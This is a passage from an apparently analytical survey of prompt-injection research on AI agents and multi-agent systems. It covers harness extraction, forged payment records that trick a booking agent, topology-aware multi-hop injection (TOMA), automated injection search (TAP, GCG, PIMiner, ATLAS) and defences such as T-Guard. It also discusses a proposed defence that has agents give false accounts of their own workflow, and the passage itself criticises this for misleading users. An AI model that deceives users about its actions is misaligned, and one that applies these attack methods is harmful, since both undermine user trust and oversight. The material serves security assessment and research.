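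A coding agent, Qwen Code with Claude Opus 4.6, turns the general design into a working copy of the harness. AHD runs this copy, whose logs the attacker can read, on the original tasks and compares its workflows with the reconstructed ones. The coding agent then proposes a change to reduce the differences. AHD accepts the change only if the copy's accuracy on a separate set of tasks does not fall. The researchers ran ten rounds, which took an average of 210 minutes in total. Accuracy usually peaked within about five rounds.

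With the same underlying model, the final copies came within 2.2% of the original agents' accuracy. Their workflows matched the originals less closely. Agreement was 42% for the first drafts and 54% after refinement, and combining information from both raised it to 66%.

The copies' high accuracy doesn't prove that they depended on stolen information. Claude Opus 4.6 is a capable programmer, and the process kept only changes that did not reduce accuracy, so the model might have produced a good harness without the reconstructed workflows. The paper doesn't compare the copies with harnesses built without those workflows. The first drafts improved other models' results by an average of 6.7% over using those models without a harness, but a generic harness might have helped too.

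### Plausible false answers as a defence

Cui and colleagues propose adding a standing instruction to the agent's context. When someone asks about its internal workflow, the agent should complete the legitimate task correctly but give a plausible, false description of how it did so. If the false descriptions vary, voting across them may not produce a coherent design.

The defence lowered injected fidelity from 83% to 48% and clean transfer from 48% to 32%. The share of details that contradicted the real workflow during the probe rose from 12% to 44%, so the agents were giving false information, not just omitting details. Average task accuracy barely changed, from 81.0% to 81.9%, although it fell from 86.7% to 80.0% for Oh-My-Pi with DeepSeek-V4.

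Protection varied widely. With DeepSeek-V4, injected fidelity fell from 74% to 28% for Oh-My-Pi, but only from 94% to 78% for Hermes. In a separate test, the researchers put workflow information directly into several models' contexts and asked the models for it. Defence instructions reduced average fidelity from about 58% to 32% for GPT-5.6, but only from 93% to 92% for DeepSeek-V4.

The researchers used one fixed instruction and didn't adapt the attack to it. They also didn't build copies from the false answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse those copies would be.

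Task accuracy also doesn't measure an important harm to users. Someone may have a good reason to ask which files an agent opened or whether it sent data to another service, and this defence could give them a false answer. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that hiding workflows makes it harder for users to notice when something has gone wrong. A refusal would protect the same information without misleading anyone. If an owner uses false answers, an assessor has to rely on logs, because even a detailed and consistent account from the agent may be wrong.

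### Designs that no outsider can tell apart

Even a perfect attack cannot always reveal the real design, because different designs may behave identically. For example, the shop's assistant could be built in two ways. In version A, one agent looks up orders and issues refunds. In version B, a coordinator sends refund requests to a separate refund agent. Both versions enforce a £50 limit with the same code and give the same fixed replies.

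| Customer's request | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| A refund of £30 | Approved | Approved |
| A refund of £80 | Passed to a person | Passed to a person |
| A question about the assistant's design | Fixed refusal | Fixed refusal |

If versions A and B give matching replies to every possible request, more probing won't help the customer tell which one is running. Everything the customer can observe has to match, including response times, since consistently slower replies would identify version B. Cui and colleagues call such designs behaviourally indistinguishable, and argue that an attacker can identify only the group that contains the real design.

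A real agent's replies vary, so two designs are indistinguishable when they produce each possible sequence of replies with the same probability. Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Daydreaming* that an attacker then cannot do better than chance at guessing which design is real. Suppose designs A and B are equally likely and the attacker guesses A with probability q. The replies contain no information about the design, so q is the same whether A or B is real. The chance of a correct guess is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever the attacker's method.

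The proof applies only to designs that match on every request, and a finite number of tests cannot show that two designs do. Version B might have a special route for orders over £1,000 that nobody has tested. A tester can report that a reconstructed design fits all the observations, but not that it is the only design that does.

### When a working copy is enough

Someone who wants to sell a rival service may not care how many agents the original has. Tsai and colleagues tested how well an attacker could copy a service's behaviour by giving it only ordinary tasks. The targets were hidden skills, which can include reference data and scripts as well as instructions.

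The Daydreaming method proposes several possible rules, then sends a task for which they predict different results. For example, a security service might escalate alerts that score above 70, or those that score 70 or more. An alert scoring exactly 70 distinguishes the two rules. The result doesn't show whether the rule is in the instructions or a script, but a copy of the service can work either way.

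Tsai and colleagues measured how much of a skill's benefit the copy reproduced:

recovered benefit = (copy − no skill) / (original − no skill)

If an agent completes 40% of tasks without the skill, 80% with the original and 70% with the copy, the original adds 40 percentage points and the copy adds 30, so the copy recovers 75% of the benefit. Across seven skills, Daydreaming recovered between 36% and 87% of the benefit, depending on which of three models ran the service. It averaged 31 to 33 requests per skill. Seeing the agent's tool calls made little difference. Daydreaming recovered 87.0% with them and 86.8% from final results alone. The evaluation used only five tasks, so these percentages are rough estimates.

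A copy that works for customers may be less useful for planning an injection. Suppose an attacker can write a note in an order record. In version A of the shop's assistant, the note enters the context of an agent that can issue refunds. In version B, it enters the coordinator's context and reaches the refund agent only if the coordinator passes it on. The two versions look the same to customers, but the same note might succeed in one and fail in the other. An assessor who develops a test on a copy therefore has to repeat it on the real system, preferably in a test environment where the owner can supply the actual design and logs.

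## How a map of the system becomes a multi-step attack

An attacker who knows what an agent checks before acting can try to fake it. That may be enough against a single agent. If one agent reads the attacker's text and another has the power to act, the attacker also needs a way to influence the second agent through the first.

### A ticket that nobody paid for

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes an attack on Varda, a fictional AI travel agent. Varda searches for flights, takes payment and then issues the booking, using separate services for flights, payments and email. Its system prompt forbids it to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record. In practice, that record is the conversation, where the payment tool's result normally appears.

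The attacker needs three pieces of information. The first is the payment rule, which Amit infers from Varda's refusals and its answers to ordinary questions. The second is that the booking tool requires a flight offer ID and a transaction ID. The third is the form of a payment record, which any customer can learn by paying for one trip and asking to see the tool's output. Offers expire and the amount has to match the price, so the attacker searches for a flight first and does the rest in the same session.

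The attacker then puts a false payment record into the conversation. This satisfies Varda's condition for booking, so Varda calls the booking tool. The flights service receives a current offer and a transaction ID in the right format, and issues the ticket without checking with the payments service that the transaction exists.

The design is at fault because Varda accepts the conversation as proof of payment, even though customers can write in it, and the flights service relies on Varda to check the payment. The harness ran every genuine tool call, so its log would show no payment, but nothing checks the log. If the flights service checked the transaction itself, the attacker's knowledge of the rule and the record would be useless.

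The shop's assistant would have the same weakness if it refunded anyone whose conversation contained a confirmation that the warehouse had received the returned goods.

Amit's example is an illustration rather than an experiment. It doesn't specify a model or a success rate, and his employer, Akamai, sells a firewall for detecting such attacks. The experiments on role confusion make the attack plausible, although some familiar forgeries failed against the models tested.

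Amit adds that the false record could arrive through a web page that Varda's trip-planning sub-agent reads. That would probably be harder, because the sub-agent would have to include the record intact in its report to the main agent.

### Where injections stop

A multi-step injection can fail at any agent on its way, and the last agent must also have a suitable tool and use it.

An injection can fail because the agent never reads it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked which meetings were scheduled for the week. When the calendar's reply contained an injection, the agent emailed data to the attacker. When the researchers moved the injection to the contact list, the agent answered from the calendar and never opened the contacts. A tester who recorded only the outcome might wrongly conclude that the agent had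 resisted the attack.

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a random string in each injection and logged how far the string travelled. In the two-agent test, the first agent read a web page and wrote a summary to a shared memory. The second read the summary and could send a report by email. Both used the same model.

| Model | Runs | String reached the shared memory | Agent sent it to the attacker |
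|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Every injection that failed did so when the first agent wrote its summary, and every injection that got into the memory succeeded. The Claude models may have recognised the attack or may have left out a sentence irrelevant to the summary. Wang did not distinguish between these explanations. The samples are small and the injections were undisguised, so the zero success rates are weak evidence about how disguised injections would perform.

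A model's resistance can also depend on how the injected text reaches it. DeepSeek followed all 8 injections that came in a tool's reply, but none of the 24 that the researcher had placed in its stored memory.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded through each channel of a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Injections in tool outputs made the target agent exceed its permitted role in 43% of attempts. The rate was 31% for injections in messages between agents and 28% for attempts to manipulate the orchestrator. If an attack had to succeed in all three ways in turn, and the chances were independent, it would succeed about 4% of the time (0.43 × 0.31 × 0.28). Even that estimate may be too high, because Paul and Nandy tested three models from 2024 and reported the highest rate among them for each attack.

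### Earlier attacks across agents

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tried to overcome these losses by adding an instruction for each agent to copy the injection into its output. They tested chains in which the first agent read a document, email or web page and later agents had roles such as summariser and editor. Agents saw the full message history in some chains and only part of the history from earlier agents in others.

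When agents had only partial histories, an injection without the copying instruction rarely compromised more than two of them. An injection with the instruction spread further, although its success rate was about 20% lower than with full histories. With partial histories, a single agent that failed to copy the text ended the attack.

Copying can also make an attack less effective. To steal data, one agent had to read the injection, another had to fetch records and a third had to write code to send them out. With full histories and more than three agents, the version without copying was about 8% better at stealing data. Lee and Tiwari suggest that copying gave each agent one more thing to get right.

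Attacks on GPT-4o failed mostly because the model ignored the injection (66% of cases, against 9% for GPT-3.5), while those on GPT-3.5 more often failed because the model took no action or made an error. When GPT-4o did accept an injection, it carried out the instructions more accurately than GPT-3.5.

Control-flow hijacking targets the decision about which agent runs next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that malicious web content or files could lead a multi-agent system to call unsafe agents and functions, and even run an attacker's code on the user's device. The attack could work even when the individual agents resisted ordinary injections. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, except that one agent makes the mistake and a different agent has the privileges. An agent that only reports what it found can mislead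 a coordinator, which then gives a harmful job to another agent that trusts the coordinator.

One proposed defence has a model check whether each call to an agent is related to the user's original goal and likely to advance it. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) got past such checks even when advanced models performed them. They argue that safety and usefulness conflict in these systems. A coordinator that never changed its plan in response to what its agents found would be safer, but couldn't do much of the work people want from it.

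Real and demonstrated attacks have grown to include more stages. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides attacks into stages, such as gaining entry and spreading to other systems, and finds that early attacks covered two or three. A later attack on coding assistants covered five.

### How TOMA plans a route

Liang and colleagues, in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, use knowledge of the topology to plan the whole journey. Their Topology-Aware Multi-Hop Attack (TOMA), released in December 2025, targets an agent that can run commands or change files but receives messages only from other agents. The attacker can query the system and plant content where one of its agents will read it, but cannot see internal messages. The attack has four stages:

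1. **Map the system.** The attacker sends probes through the public interface and reconstructs the agents' roles and links. In tests with GPT-4o, these maps had an average F1 of 0.94 for both agents and links.
2. **Choose a route.** The entry point must be an agent that reads outside content, such as web pages or files. The target must have powerful tools. A model of how an injection spreads then ranks the routes between them.
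3. **Write an instruction for each agent on the route.** A language model starts with the target and works backwards, enclosing each instruction in one for the agent before it. Each instruction fits the agent's inferred role and the way it normally hands over work.
4. **Plant the result.** The attacker puts the combined instructions in content that the entry agent will read.

The researchers illustrate this with LangManus, an open-source framework in which a browsing agent reads the web and a file manager can delete files. The malicious text looks like a legitimate subtask. Following the system's normal route, the browsing agent reports it to a supervisor, the supervisor passes it to a planner, and the planner assigns the deletion to the file manager.

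### The spread model

TOMA gives each agent a contamination value between 0 (clean) and 1 (fully contaminated). The entry agent starts at 1 and the others at 0. At each step, the model first calculates the influence on agent i from the agents that send it messages:

Iᵢ(t) = (average contamination of i's senders at step t − 1)ᵖ

It then updates the agent's own value:

Tᵢ(t) = Tᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − Tᵢ(t − 1)) · Iᵢ(t)

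At each step, the agent's value rises by the influence times the remaining gap between that value and 1. The exponent p weakens the effect of partial contamination. If one of an agent's two senders is fully contaminated and the other stays clean, the average is 0.5, and with p = 1.4 the influence is 0.5^1.4 = 0.38. The agent's value is 0.38 after one step and 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.61 after two. If only one of three senders is contaminated, the influence is (1/3)^1.4 = 0.21.

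| Step | Only sender contaminated | One of two senders | One of three senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Contamination passes 0.9 at the fifth step with two senders and at the tenth with three. Clean messages therefore delay contamination in this model but never reverse it. The delay matters only if the agents exchange several rounds of messages, so it would not matter in a service that handles each request in a single pass.

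TOMA scores each route by adding up its agents' contamination values, with a discount for distance from the entry point:

P(route) = Σ δᵈ · Tᵢ

Here d is the number of hand-overs from the entry agent, and δ is 0.9 in the published example. A fully contaminated route of four agents scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, while one of seven agents scores 5.22. Longer routes tend to score higher because each extra agent adds to the total. In one test system where the shortest route had four agents, TOMA chose one with seven.

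This is odd, because each hand-over gives the attack another chance to fail. The score measures the amount of contamination along the way, not how likely the target is to act.

### Results

Liang and colleagues tested TOMA on three open-source frameworks: Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL. They built five topologies in each and used three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1). The user's task was to summarise a web page or explain a code repository. The attacker's goal was either a harmless diversion, such as running an unrelated diagnostic command, or a harmful action, such as deleting files. They ran each of the 180 combinations 50 times.

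The two older attacks, which worked in up to 76.7% of attempts on single agents, had never succeeded on these frameworks. TOMA succeeded in 40 to 78% of attempts, depending on the configuration. An attack counted as successful only if the system carried out the injected instruction.

Attack success depended most on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most vulnerable and GPT-4o the least. Star and tree networks, where central agents relay many messages, were generally more vulnerable than chains and than meshes, which have many links between agents. Harmless diversions succeeded more often than harmful actions.

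The researchers also measured how often the injection got past the entry agent, which allows a rough estimate of how often it failed later. In Magentic-One with GPT-4o, the entry agent passed on a diversion in 64% of attempts when it read the page visually and 74% when it read text, an average of 69%. The complete attack succeeded in 50% of attempts in the seven-agent chain, so about 72% of the injections that got past the entry agent reached their goal. If the failures were spread evenly over the six hand-overs, an injection would survive each one about 95% of the time.

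Liang and colleagues then tested two popular open-source applications, GPT Researcher, which writes research reports, and TradingAgents, which recommends trades. TOMA succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios, or 85%, and the successful scenarios took four rounds on average. The 85% isn't comparable with the earlier 40 to 78%, because the attacker could revise the injection up to ten times per scenario and needed only one success. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of working, about 85% of scenarios would succeed within ten attempts.

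Most of these attacks also had a different goal, which was to bias a report or a trading recommendation, for example through false text in a news summary. In one scenario, contaminated material from a first analysis entered the system's memory and influenced its later recommendation on an unrelated stock. These are real harms, but an attacker might cause some of them with false information alone, without instructing an agent to do anything.

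The three failures show how a system's structure can stop an attack. In two scenarios, the contaminated text reached only saved files that no agent read again. In the third, the entry channel carried numerical market indicators in a table, a format that left little room for instructions.

### What the topology contributes

Liang and colleagues repeated the tests without parts of TOMA. In one version, the attacker had no map and the entry agent spread the injection as widely as it could. In another, the attacker had the map but took the shortest route instead of using the spread model. The table shows the results for harmless diversions with GPT-4o, averaged over the three frameworks.

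| Topology | Full TOMA | Map, shortest route | No map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 58% | 59% | 18% |
| Chain | 49% | 49% | 16% |
| Ring | 53% | 53% | 17% |
| Star | 59% | 39% | 19% |
| Mesh | 47% | 25% | 15% |

Removing the map cost the attacker between 32 and 41 percentage points. For harmful actions with the same model, success fell from between 40 and 54% to between 2 and 8%. The spread model made no clear difference in trees, chains and rings, where there is often only one sensible route. It helped in stars and meshes. (A pure star has only one route between two outer agents, through the centre, so the tested star must have had extra links.)

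The drop in attack success without a map overstates the value of knowing the links between agents, because the attacker also loses the agents' roles, which TOMA uses to word each instruction. Testing the attack with the roles but not the links would separate the two effects. Another useful test would use a map that a language model guessed from the system's purpose, since the tests of MASLeak showed that such guesses are partly right.

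Separate evidence suggests that agents' roles strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on six existing multi-agent designs. In a preliminary experiment that kept the topology fixed and changed the agents' roles, the same attack almost always succeeded with some sets of roles and was largely ineffective with others.

How often an attack succeeds also depends on the task. When agents using GPT-4o-mini debated an answer, hijacking attempts succeeded in 17% of cases on maths problems and 100% on programming problems. No attempt succeeded against the CAMEL design on medical questions, but CAMEL answered only 7% of those questions correctly even without an attack. An and colleagues suggest that it may have failed to carry out the injected instructions rather than resisted them.

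Their attacker is stronger than TOMA's in some tests, because it can alter an agent's role description or the messages between agents. The results still show that an assessor can't rank designs by topology alone. A map that lists links without roles, tools and typical tasks leaves out much of what determines whether an attack works.

### Whether the spread model is validated

Liang and colleagues tested the spread model in Magentic-One with GPT-4o by letting the entry agent broadcast an injection. They used embeddings to measure how similar each agent's output was to the injected instruction. The pattern across agents broadly matched the predictions, although the spread model usually predicted more contamination than they observed.

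But similar text does not mean that an agent obeyed. The broadcast resembles the version of TOMA without a map, so the next table compares the similarity scores with that attack's success rate for the target agent, with p = 1.4 and harmless diversions. It leaves out the tree because the paper's description and its predictions conflict about which agent was the entry point.

| Topology | Predicted contamination | Measured similarity | Success without a map | Success of full TOMA |
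|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.00 | 0.90 | 16% | 50% |
| Ring | 1.00 | 0.90 | 16% | 50% |
| Mesh | 1.00 | 0.90 | 16% | 48% |
| Star | 0.08 | 0.22 | 18% | 56% |

The model did not predict which systems were easier to attack, though it may describe how text spreads. The target in the star had by far the lowest predicted contamination and the lowest similarity, yet attacks on it succeeded slightly more often. In the chain, the instruction reached the target almost intact, but the attack without a map still failed 84% of the time, and 96% of the time for harmful actions.

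The spread model also has no term for how readily an agent follows or drops an injection. In Wang's two-agent test, it would give the second agent a value of 1.00 whichever language model that agent used, but the actual results ranged from no successes to success in every run. The exponent can't correct this, because it applies equally to all agents and has no effect when an agent's only sender is fully contaminated.

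The evidence supports using the spread model only as a planning aid. Its routes worked better than the shortest ones in the star and the mesh, but Liang and colleagues tested only one arrangement of each. They attribute the advantage to repeated exposure along the longer route. They did not compare the model's routes with random or deliberately long ones, so the scoring formula may not explain the advantage. An assessor could use the model to decide which routes to test first, but shouldn't treat a low score as evidence of safety.

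### An attacker who can both query and plant

TOMA requires the same attacker to use the system and write content that the system reads. How realistic this is depends on how the system is deployed.

- **A public service with open accounts.** The attacker can map it as a customer, and the map is useful if all customers get the same design.
- **Software on the victim's own computer.** The attacker cannot query the victim's copy but can install another one. Extra agents, tools or settings on the victim's computer may make the map wrong.
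- **A company's internal system.** An outsider may be able to send it an email or a document but not ask it questions. The attacker would need an insider's help, a leaked design or a good guess.

In Liang and colleagues' scenario, a system on a user's computer or with a cloud provider manages files and runs commands. They tested systems they ran themselves, so they always mapped and attacked the same design. The experiments don't measure how much less successful an attack would be if the attacker mapped one copy and attacked another.

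The tested topologies were also fixed. If a system plans a new workflow for each request, the map may not match the workflow for the task that leads an agent to the attacker's page. TOMA's probes could make this mismatch worse because they contain a request to involve as many relevant agents as possible. In the experiments on Agent Harness Distillation, workflows with a probe often differed from those without one.

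A real attacker might also lack feedback. Someone who only plants a web page normally doesn't learn whether it worked, so they couldn't revise it over ten rounds, as was done in the tests of the two applications. A customer of a public service, however, could test the attack on their own account first. An assessor should therefore find out whether the same person can query the system, influence what it reads and see the results.

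### T-Guard

Liang and colleagues also propose a defence, T-Guard. It takes a screenshot of each page an entry agent reads, extracts the visible text and summarises it with a small language model. It then compares this summary with the agent's own. A similarity of 0.8 or less raises an alert, because something on the page may have misled the agent.

After an alert, T-Guard estimates which other agents are at risk, using a simplified spread model without the exponent. It subtracts each agent's estimated contamination from 1 to get a trust score, then chooses to guard an agent near the least trusted one. T-Guard logs that agent's activity, limits it to low-risk operations or blocks it, depending on its contamination.

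The researchers tested a prototype on Magentic-One with GPT-4o. In 1,000 runs, half of them with injections, the prototype detected about 94% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on about 3.6% of harmless inputs. The average success rate of complete attacks fell from about 48% to 5.2%.

The headline figure of 94.8% blocked is 100% minus the 5.2% of attacks that still succeeded. It includes attacks that would have failed anyway, and by the same measure the undefended system "blocked" about 52%. T-Guard stopped about 43 out of every 48 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, or 89%, which is still a large reduction.

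It's unclear how much the topology contributed to this. If every detection had ended the attack, detecting 94% would have reduced success from 48% to about 3%, even without trust scores. Liang and colleagues measured how much computation the page check used on its own, but not how many attacks it stopped on its own, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the trust scores helped.

The false alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where few pages contain injections. If one page in 1,000 contained one, T-Guard would raise about 37 alerts per 1,000 pages, and only about one would be genuine. The researchers report that T-Guard reduced throughput by 8.2% under normal load, but they don't report how often it stopped the system from completing legitimate tasks.

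The test used one framework and one model, and the researchers do not report attacks adapted to the defence. The prototype relies on each agent to read a shared file of rules before it acts and to enforce them itself. That is adequate if ordinary code reads the file and refuses forbidden operations, but if a language model decides whether to comply, the injection may already be influencing that decision.

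## Measuring how much access and inside knowledge add to an attack

Suppose a tester spends a week mapping the shop's assistant and then gets it to issue a false refund in 30% of attempts. That rate doesn't show that the map helped, because an attacker who knew nothing about the design might also have succeeded 30% of the time. To measure how much the map helped, the tester needs a second series of attempts by an attacker who hasn't seen it. Both series should have the same goal, target and number of tries, and should use the same model to write the attacks and the same check for success.

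### What to compare

With the owner's help, an assessor can vary the attacker's knowledge in steps.

| What the attacker has | What the result adds |
|---|---|
| The service's public description | The success rate without inside knowledge |
| A design that a language model guessed from the description | The value of a good guess |
| A design that a tester recovered by probing | The value of probing beyond guessing |
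| The real design, from the owner | The effect of a complete leak |

Liang and colleagues made part of this comparison by removing TOMA's map, but that denied the attacker information about the agents' roles as well as their links.

Small tests can be misleading. Suppose an attack succeeds in 18 of 100 attempts with the map and 12 of 100 without it. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.18 × 0.82/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100), or about 5 points. The 95% interval runs from −4 to 16 points, so the map may have added nothing. With 1,000 attempts on each side, the same rates would give an interval of 3 to 9 points.

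When an attack almost never succeeds, the assessor can compare how far it gets. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses Reach@k, the share of test cases in which the agent makes the kth tool call on a reference path to the harm, counting only paths with at least k calls. For a false refund, the path might be an order lookup followed by a refund. If the map raises Reach@1 from 20% to 60% but Reach@2 stays near zero, the map helped with the lookup, but something still stopped the refund.

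But the agent may make the first call anyway, because the customer's own request needs it. The same paper found that overlap between the tools for the user's task and those on the malicious path had almost no association with final success, but a positive association (about 0.2) with a score for progress along the path. Running the same tasks without an injection would show how much of this progress is ordinary work.

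### Searching for an injection with and without the model's weights

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) varied two other kinds of knowledge in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*: access to the model's weights, and knowledge of the exact task the user would give the agent. They assumed throughout that the attacker knew the prompt templates and tool schemas, so their results don't measure how much extracting those would add to an attack.

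The researchers used AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. Ordinary code checks whether the agent really sent the email or moved the money. In each of the four domains, they paired each of five user tasks with each of four attacker goals, for a total of 80 pairs. They attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, as well as GPT-5.

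Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) needs only black-box access. It works in a loop:

1. An attacker model, here GPT-5, writes several candidate injections.
2. The target agent meets each candidate while doing the user's task.
3. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, scores the agent's response from 1 to 10 according to how far it went along with the attacker's goal.
4. The search keeps the eight best candidates, and the attacker model writes three new versions of each, using the scores and the agent's responses.

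The search ends when the score passes a threshold or after five rounds, which allows roughly 100 candidates.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) needs the weights. It leaves the attacker's goal in plain words and puts 15 adjustable tokens on either side. The researchers then choose a sentence y\* in which the agent agrees to carry out the goal, and GCG tries to make that sentence more likely by reducing

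loss = −log P(y\* | context with the injection)

The gradient of the loss indicates which token replacements are likely to reduce it. At each of 800 steps, GCG tries 256 replacements and keeps the best one. The result is usually a readable instruction surrounded by apparent nonsense.

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, user's task known | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, user's task unknown | 45.2% | 4.7% |
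| GCG, user's task known | 23.0% | Under 1% |
| GCG, user's task unknown | 24.1% | Under 1% |

GCG needs access to a model's weights, and GPT-5's are secret, so the GCG figures for GPT-5 come from injections the researchers had optimised on the open models. They didn't test TAP on Gemma3-4B because they lacked suitable software.

TAP did much better than GCG on Qwen3-4B despite having less access, but TAP, unlike GCG, uses an attacker model to write the injection. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the attacker model, TAP's success rate with an unknown task fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's 24.1%. An assessor who gives the informed attacker a better model than the uninformed attacker could therefore mistake the effect of the model for the effect of the information.

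Another of their experiments tests how much the gradient contributes. They ran GCG with random token replacements instead of the ones the gradient favoured and kept everything else the same. On two of the domains, the random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the standard version in about 25%, so the gradient apparently added nothing there. But choosing the best replacement still required the model's output probabilities, so even the random version had more access than a customer would.

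Knowing the user's exact task also made no difference to TAP's average success. To test attacks on an unknown task, the researchers optimised one reusable injection on 18 pairs from three domains. It worked almost as well in the fourth domain, travel, on Qwen3-4B but never worked there on GPT-5, so some knowledge of the setting may matter more against a stronger model. The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 fitted the task's documents and tools, while cruder claims of authority were often enough for Qwen3-4B.

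### What carries over from one model to another

An attacker who can't query the target may develop an injection on a different model. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using 20 of the task pairs.

| Model | Task known | Task unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
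| Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Knowing which family of models an agent uses helps a great deal with this type of attack, and an outsider can often infer the family from the agent's writing style. The test covers only GCG's strings from a single source model, so it doesn't show that injections in ordinary language would fail in the same way.

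In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that written strategies carry over much better. Their system, PIMiner, keeps a library of files, each describing a type of injection, the models and tasks it suits, and when it fails. For each new case, one model picks up to three relevant files. An attacker model then writes an injection and revises it after each failure, for up to ten attempts. Afterwards, a third model adds any new strategies to the library and narrows the stated scope of strategies that keep failing.

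The researchers built the library by attacking four models, then also used it on five others. The table shows the share of 30 AgentDojo cases and 21 IPIArena cases in which PIMiner succeeded within ten attempts. IPIArena is a benchmark that includes coding and browsing agents.

| Target | Used to build the library | IPIArena | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
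| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures amount to one success on each benchmark.

To test whether the library caused the success on new models, Wang, Yin and colleagues also ran the attack without the library and without PIMiner's notes on earlier cases against the same target. The attacker still had ten attempts and could learn from its own failures. Adding the library and the notes raised average success on four new models by about 20 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker, and by about 18 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The library also raised the success of a simpler search method from 14% to 52%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker and GPT-4o-mini as the target.

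These gains are for the library as a whole, so they don't show which strategies transferred best. They also don't contradict the GCG results, because PIMiner wrote new text for every target and reused only the strategies.

The library covers how models behave, not a particular service's prompts or topology, so an attacker can have it before sending any probes. A test of whether mapping a system helps should therefore give the attacker without the map such a library too. Otherwise the difference between the two attackers' results will include general skill that any prepared attacker would have.

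### ATLAS and the value of profiling

*ATLAS*, presented at ICML 2026, is more relevant to the question of design. Its attack, also called ATLAS, profiles a multi-agent system's defences before choosing a route of attack. Dreadnode's documentation for a commercial version, *Red Teaming an Agent*, says the profile covers six properties, including how strictly the system restricts access to its tools, how easily requests pass between agents and how well it separates their memories.

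ATLAS represents each property as a set of probabilities that it updates after every attempt. In a simple version, "weakly guarded" and "strongly guarded" might each start with a count of 1. If three attempts all indicate strong guarding, the counts become 1 and 4, and the probability of strong guarding is 4/5, or 80%. ATLAS then chooses among eight modes of attack, each combining a strategy, a place to inject text and a number of turns. If an agent agrees to a request but doesn't call the tool, ATLAS tries again through another agent.

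The researchers set 25 objectives across four simulated business systems (finance, software deployment, healthcare and security monitoring) and tested four models.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries per objective |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 85.9% | 5.7 |
| GOAT | 82.5% | 10.7 |
| TAP | 75.3% | 9.3 |
| Crescendo | 63.1% | 10.7 |

ATLAS uses 47% fewer queries than GOAT, but its success rate is only 3.4 percentage points higher. The paper's abstract gives no result for ATLAS without profiling. The rival attacks lack profiling, ATLAS's method of choosing routes, and its retries through other agents, so any of these could explain the difference. A useful control would choose at random among the same eight modes and keep the retries.

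Dreadnode's version can inject text into a tool's output or a message between agents, and it can read the target's tool calls. A customer of the research service could do none of this, so if the tested version had the same access, 85.9% is a poor estimate of what a customer could achieve. The success rate also depends on the model. In a wider test on ten models, 62.9% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 0.7% against Claude Opus 4.6.

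ATLAS checks for success soundly, by looking for tool calls that actually ran instead of promises to make them. This matters because a judge's predictions can be unreliable. Hofer and colleagues found that when TAP's judge predicted success, the attack had succeeded only 52% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 29% of the time on GPT-5.

### Repeated attempts

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

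P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence stops 98% of single attempts, an attacker who can try 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), assuming the attempts are independent.

Attack attempts are seldom independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. The table compares two systems in which an attacker's first try succeeds 2% of the time. In one, every task is equally vulnerable. In the other, each try has a 20% chance of succeeding against one task in ten, and the rest are immune.

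| Tries | All tasks equally vulnerable | One task in ten vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 10% |

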